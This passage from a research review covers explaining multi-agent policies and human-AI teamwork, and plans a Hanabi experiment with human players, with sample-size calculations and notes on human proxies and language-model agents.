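Announced plans don't explain why a robot has *not* done something. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) developed a way to answer three kinds of question about a team of trained agents: when certain agents do a task, why they don't do it in a given situation, and what the team does afterwards.

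Their program runs the team many times and records the order in which each agent completes its tasks. It combines these records into a diagram showing which tasks came before others. The agents have no shared clock, so the order is sometimes unknown. Suppose robots 2 and 4 finish task A and then do task C together, while robot 1 does task B elsewhere. The records show that A came before C, but B could have come before or after C. If a user asks when robots 2 and 4 do task C, the program looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates the moments when they did it from the moments when they didn't. It might answer that the team must complete A first and may also need to complete B.

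Boggess and colleagues tested the diagrams and the answers in separate studies, comparing each with a method adapted from work on single agents. With summaries based on the diagrams, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 with the older method. In the other study, 21 people used the program's explanations to predict what a search-and-rescue team would do. They got significantly more answers right on all three kinds of question and rated the explanations higher for understanding, satisfaction and trust.

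The older method left out everything uncertain, so some of the gain may come just from giving people information they needed to answer the questions. Neither study had a group without any explanation. More importantly, the participants never worked with the robots. They read the material and answered questions with no other task to do, much like the people who watched Minecraft and learned to predict the agent from its trees. Better predictions in that setting need not lead to better teamwork, as the Minecraft building times show.

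The answers also describe patterns in the recorded runs, not how the agents decide. If the robots happened to finish A before C in every run, the program could present A as a requirement for C even though the robots would have done C without it. A person who relied on this might rush to finish A unnecessarily. Some answers are far too long to use. In a simulated warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, the explanations of when agents do a task contained 153 conditions that might apply and none that definitely did.

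### Information that can change a decision

Far more research exists on AI systems that advise people than on agents that act alongside them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Neither result differed significantly depending on whether the AI gave explanations.

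Explanations may still help in some experiments and hurt in others. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) summarizes earlier work more narrowly, as showing that explanations do not reliably improve team performance when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. The meta-analysis also provides little direct evidence about cooperative games. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The analysis included only tasks that both the person and the AI could do alone, which rules out a game like *Gnomes at Night*, where a player may need a partner to get past a wall.

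Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and an AI together did better than people alone when people were the more accurate of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at classifying pictures of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81% on the birds alone and 90% with the AI's help. On the reviews they scored 55% alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

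Skilled people therefore benefited from help with the birds, but help slowed skilled Minecraft players. The reason may be that advice about a bird can correct a wrong answer, while a description of what a cooperative agent is doing may not change an expert's next move. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) similarly found, in records of four tasks, that an AI's advice reduced people's errors more when it added more to what their own judgements already contained.

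Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, turned this idea into a rule for when to show information:

value of showing it = expected error without it − expected error with it

Their program estimates this value for each case from records of people who decided with and without the information. It shows the information only where the value is positive and, if it can do so only a limited number of times, chooses the cases with the highest value. In records of people sorting genuine emails from fraudulent ones, always showing an AI's verdict lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%. Showing it only in the roughly 30% of cases with the highest estimated value raised accuracy to about 81%.

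The researchers then compared this program with people's own choices about when to ask for help, in two studies with 545 participants in total. People identified noisy images slightly better when the program chose (80% against 77%), but there was no significant difference on the emails. One possible reason is that people followed the AI's verdict 85% of the time when the program showed it unprompted, but 96% of the time when they had asked for it. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people may value advice less if they didn't request it. But people probably ask when they are unsure, which also makes them more likely to accept the answer, so the gap may not mean that they value unrequested advice less.

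These studies tested verdicts rather than descriptions of an agent's rules or plans, but the same calculation applies. Suppose a Hanabi player could read the rules of the agent IGGI, which discards its oldest card when it doesn't know that any of its cards are useless. Knowing this rule helps when the agent's oldest card is playable, because the player can give a hint about the card before the agent discards it. If the oldest card is worthless, the rule gives the player no reason to act differently. An experienced player who already expects a partner to discard the oldest card might gain nothing from reading the rule in either case.

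## Planning a test that can isolate the effect of readable actions

To test readable actions alone, researchers should let people learn about an agent only from its moves, without showing them its rules, plans or reasons. They would also have to separate the effects of the agent's hints, its discards and how often its hints touch playable cards, because the Intentional and Outer agents differed in all three in the 2017 experiment.

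### Choosing the contrast

Four agents can separate the effect of giving hints by intent from the effect of reading them by intent:

| | Takes the human's hints literally | Reads the human's hints by intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives simple hints** | Control | Control with Full's way of reading |
| **Chooses hints by intent** | Intentional | Full |

Comparing the two rows shows whether an agent that conveys its intentions makes a better partner, and comparing the columns shows whether it helps for the agent to read the human's intent. The 2017 experiment had no agent that gave simple hints but interpreted the human's hints by their intent, so it couldn't show whether each ability helps more when the agent also has the other.

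All four agents should discard by the same rule. Discarding the oldest card that has received no hint is reasonable, because many players expect it. The agents should also take the same amount of time for every move, since people draw conclusions from pauses.

The control agent should hint at playable cards as often as Intentional does, but without predicting how the human will respond. Researchers could start from IGGI's hint rule, which names a playable card's rank, or its colour if the partner already knows the rank. This rule can produce hints that Intentional would not give, such as "rank 2" when the human might then play the wrong 2.

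In simulated games, IGGI's hints touched playable cards about as often as Intentional's did with people. A pilot study would have to confirm the match, because the share of touched cards that are playable depends on the partner and on how researchers average it. Fukushima and colleagues found that this share was 57.4% for Full when every card counted equally, but 68.6% when every participant counted equally. If the shares differ in the pilot, changing the control's rule is better than correcting for the difference afterwards. The number of playable cards depends partly on how well the game has gone, so a correction could remove some of the effect under study.

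With the shares matched, the test measures only whether choosing hints by intent helps beyond pointing at playable cards. To measure the full benefit of Intentional's hints, researchers would need a fifth agent that uses Outer's hints and the shared discard rule.

Fukushima and colleagues also suggest swapping partners to learn how people use hints. After several games, the software could replace Intentional with the control without telling the player. Someone who simply plays the newest hinted card would keep doing so, but someone who had learned to rely on Intentional's habits would probably misplay at first and then respond differently.

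### Partners, decks and rules

Before recruiting human players, researchers should check that the agents play sensibly with several kinds of programs. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) trained five agents separately by self-play. Every pairing among the five averaged between 17.8 and 19.3 points, yet the agents did very poorly with simple rule-based programs. The choice of test partners also affects the average. Piers, one of the rule-based programs, averaged 11.5 points across seven partners, but 16.1 without the two that play at random or recklessly.

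Researchers should recruit both regular and casual players and randomly assign the players in each group to agents. In the 2021 study by Siu and colleagues, experienced players disliked the Other-Play agent far more than less experienced players did, so an average over a mixed sample could hide opposite reactions.

Every agent should face the same decks, so that none gets easier deals. A program can shuffle a few hundred decks in advance and use each one once with every agent. With only five decks, as in the first games of 2017, the result could depend on quirks of those deals.

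One practice game is enough to teach people the interface, ideally with a program that isn't part of the study. The first scored game is the best test of whether a stranger can read an agent's hints, and people who had practised with their assigned agent would already know some of its habits. Everyone should then play the same number of games, perhaps four. Fukushima and colleagues calculate that participation in 2017 was so uneven that, when plays count equally, the 228 participants in the released games are statistically equivalent to only about seven equally active ones.

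Participants should know they are playing with a program, but not which one or what the study compares. All the agents should have the same name and introduction. The researchers should register their main measure and analysis in advance so they can't pick whichever result looks best.

Players also need to know the scoring rule, because it determines when a risky play is worthwhile. Strict scoring is the better choice for the main result because it is the published rule and fully reflects the damage when misread hints end a game. The software should enforce the other rules too. In 2017, 22.5% of the released games included a discard that the standard rules forbid.

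### What to measure

| Measure | How to collect it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Record the strict score of every game | Differences in skill between players |
| Misplays after a hint | Check whether the person's next play fails | People who stop playing cards also stop misplaying |
| Prediction | Ask what the agent will do next in set positions | Some moves are obvious whatever the agent |
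| Stated understanding | Ask for ratings after the last scored game | A good score may raise the rating |
| Preference | Let people choose a partner for one more paid game | The order in which they met the agents |

When a person misplays, researchers should record whether the hint touched the card they played. The rates Fukushima and colleagues report for the 2017 games count the person's next play whether or not the hint touched that card. Researchers could take the questions about understanding from the cooperativity scales of Attig and colleagues.

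People can only say which kind of hint they prefer after trying both. After the four scored games, each person could play a few more with the agent that differs from their first one only in how it chooses hints. The main comparison of scores would exclude these extra games, since habits learned with one agent may carry over to the next.

The prediction test would also come after the scored games, because asking during a game would prompt participants to think about the agent's intentions, which could change how they play. Participants would see perhaps 20 positions as they would appear on the screen and predict the agent's next action in each. Researchers would compare these predictions with what the agent does.

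Predictions test understanding better than ratings do because a prediction can be marked right or wrong. Someone who misread half the agent's hints may never have noticed, and may still report understanding the agent well.

The test should use positions in which Intentional and the control act differently. There are up to 20 legal actions, but some moves are obvious, so people guessing would be right more than once in 20 tries. People who played with either agent should predict the moves of both. If they have learned something about their own partner, they should predict its moves better than people who played with the other agent do.

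Even if people predict Intentional well and score highly with it, their understanding may not have caused the high score. An experiment could test this by changing what people know while keeping the agent the same. Researchers would tell a random half of Intentional's partners that when it points at a card that might be playable, the card is nearly always playable. They would tell the other half something true but useless. Any difference in score would then come from what people knew about the agent.

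### How many people

The number of participants depends on how much scores vary and how small a difference the study should detect. For a comparison of two equal groups, with each person playing one game, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the study would detect a true difference of the chosen size four times in five. In the 2,040 released games, the standard deviation (SD) was 8.5 points under strict scoring and 5.7 under partial scoring. For a 3-point difference under strict scoring, the formula gives 15.7 × 8.5² ÷ 3², or about 126 people per group.

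| Difference to detect | Strict scoring | Partial scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 126 per group | 57 per group |
| 2 points | 284 per group | 128 per group |
| 1 point | 1,134 per group | 510 per group |

A test with partial scoring appears to need far fewer people, but the difference between agents may also be smaller. An agent whose hints mainly prevent third misplays gains more when games that end in a third misplay score zero.

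The SD of 8.5 is slightly high because it includes differences between the three agents' average scores. Without them, the SD is about 7.6, which would reduce the required sample size from 126 to about 102.

In the four-agent design, each row of the table counts as a group, so detecting a 3-point difference between the rows would take 63 people per agent, or 252 in all. It would take four times as many, about 1,000, to test whether the benefit of intentional hints is 3 points larger when the agent also reads by intent.

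Intentional and Outer differed by 9.2 points in the released games under strict scoring, and 14 people per group would be enough to detect a gap that large. But the new control would point at playable cards as often as Intentional does, which would probably remove much of the gap, so planning for a difference of 2 or 3 points is safer.

Having each person play several games reduces the number of people needed, but by less than the number of games suggests. If *r* is the correlation between two games by the same person, the number needed shrinks by this factor:

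(1 + (games − 1) × *r*) ÷ games

Suppose *r* is 0.3, a value that researchers would have to check in a pilot. If each person plays four games, the factor is 0.475, so the test needs 60 people per group instead of 126. Treating the games as independent would give 32, which is far too few. Adding more games per person can't bring the number below 38 per group, because extra games don't average out differences between people.

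If everyone played one game with each agent, the study would need about 88 people in total instead of 252, assuming the same correlation. But people who have just played with Intentional may trust the next agent's hints too much, as Eger and colleagues suspected in 2017. Randomizing the order of the agents balances this effect between them but doesn't remove it.

A small study that finds no difference doesn't show that two agents are equally good. With 20 people per group and one game each, the 95% margin of error is more than 5 points either way. Such a study would miss a true 3-point difference about four times in five. To show that the agents are practically equal, researchers would first have to decide the largest difference that wouldn't matter. If they chose 2 points, they would need about 310 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out anything larger, assuming the agents really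 are equal.

### What simulated humans can replace

Simulated players could do some of the preliminary work. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* presents four of them, called human proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. The researchers first trained neural networks to copy people by predicting each player's next move from what that player had seen so far in the game. The two-player copies were fragile and scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with themselves. The networks then improved through self-play, with a penalty for straying from the copy:

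training loss = (1 − λ) × loss from playing the game + λ × distance from the copy

The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 points at λ = 0.3 and 23.0 at λ = 0.2, and they almost never scored zero at either setting. In a separate test, an agent trained without the penalty predicted 33% of people's moves, while one trained at λ = 0.2 predicted 63%.

The finished two-player proxies also predicted 63% of moves in human games they hadn't trained on, and the person's move was among their top four choices 95% of the time. The three-player proxies predicted only 43% to 44%. When a token was available, the two-player proxies gave hints on 45% to 48% of turns, compared with 47% for people. This similarity is weaker evidence, because two players can hint equally often but give entirely different hints.

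The players in these data are not typical. All of them used the H-Group conventions taught by the hanab.live community, and their two-player games averaged 23.1 points. The lowest score in those games was 1, so the data apparently leave out games that ended on a third misplay. In Fukushima and colleagues' study of human pairs from the same site, 20.5% of games ended that way. The proxies may therefore be least realistic in games where people misread hints until they lose, which are the games that matter most here.

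The researchers had not yet tested the proxies in games with people. The proxies respond to earlier events in a game but don't learn from one game to the next. Researchers still need to test with people to measure understanding and preference.

The proxies can help researchers find faults in an agent and discard weak candidates before using participants' time. But they run on a server, and a team that registers its experiment gets only one run of 1,000 games per player count, so they are better for a final check than for repeated tuning. Intentional may also do worse with the proxies than with casual players, because it doesn't use any of the H-Group conventions.

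### Which current agents to test with people

These are some of the challenge's first two-player results with the proxies, under strict scoring:

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained to partner a copy of human play | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told them | 5.43 | 0 |

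A new study should include the level-4 agent as a strong benchmark. It also did well with people in the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues. The new study should also include the agent trained to partner a copy of human play. That agent learned from only the small public set of human games, so its results with people would show how well an agent can do with a modest amount of human data. The proxies should play with people too, to test whether they are realistic enough to stand in for human players.

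DeepSeek-R1 is a language model with no special training in Hanabi. Its median score of zero means that at least half its games ended on a third misplay, though it played only 100 games in each version, while the other agents played 1,000. It scored much higher under different conditions in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, where Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models, each in teams of two to five copies of itself. With partial scoring, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in the two-player game.

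The best models in the study, including o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points when the program listed what each card could still be. When the models had to keep their own notes from turn to turn instead, average scores fell by about 1.2 points for o3 and 3.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each average for a given team size comes from only ten games. Newer models have overtaken these, so researchers should choose a current one and measure its play again, starting with the proxies and strict scoring.

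A language model would be particularly useful for this experiment because researchers could instruct the same model to consider its partner's likely response or to ignore it. But the wording of a prompt can change more than the hints. Ramesh and colleagues found that with a minimal prompt, o4-mini discarded only when it had run out of hint tokens, but it discarded more often when the prompt included strategy advice and a list of possible cards. To avoid this, researchers could use the model only to choose which hint to give, and use ordinary code to determine when to give one and to handle every play and discard.
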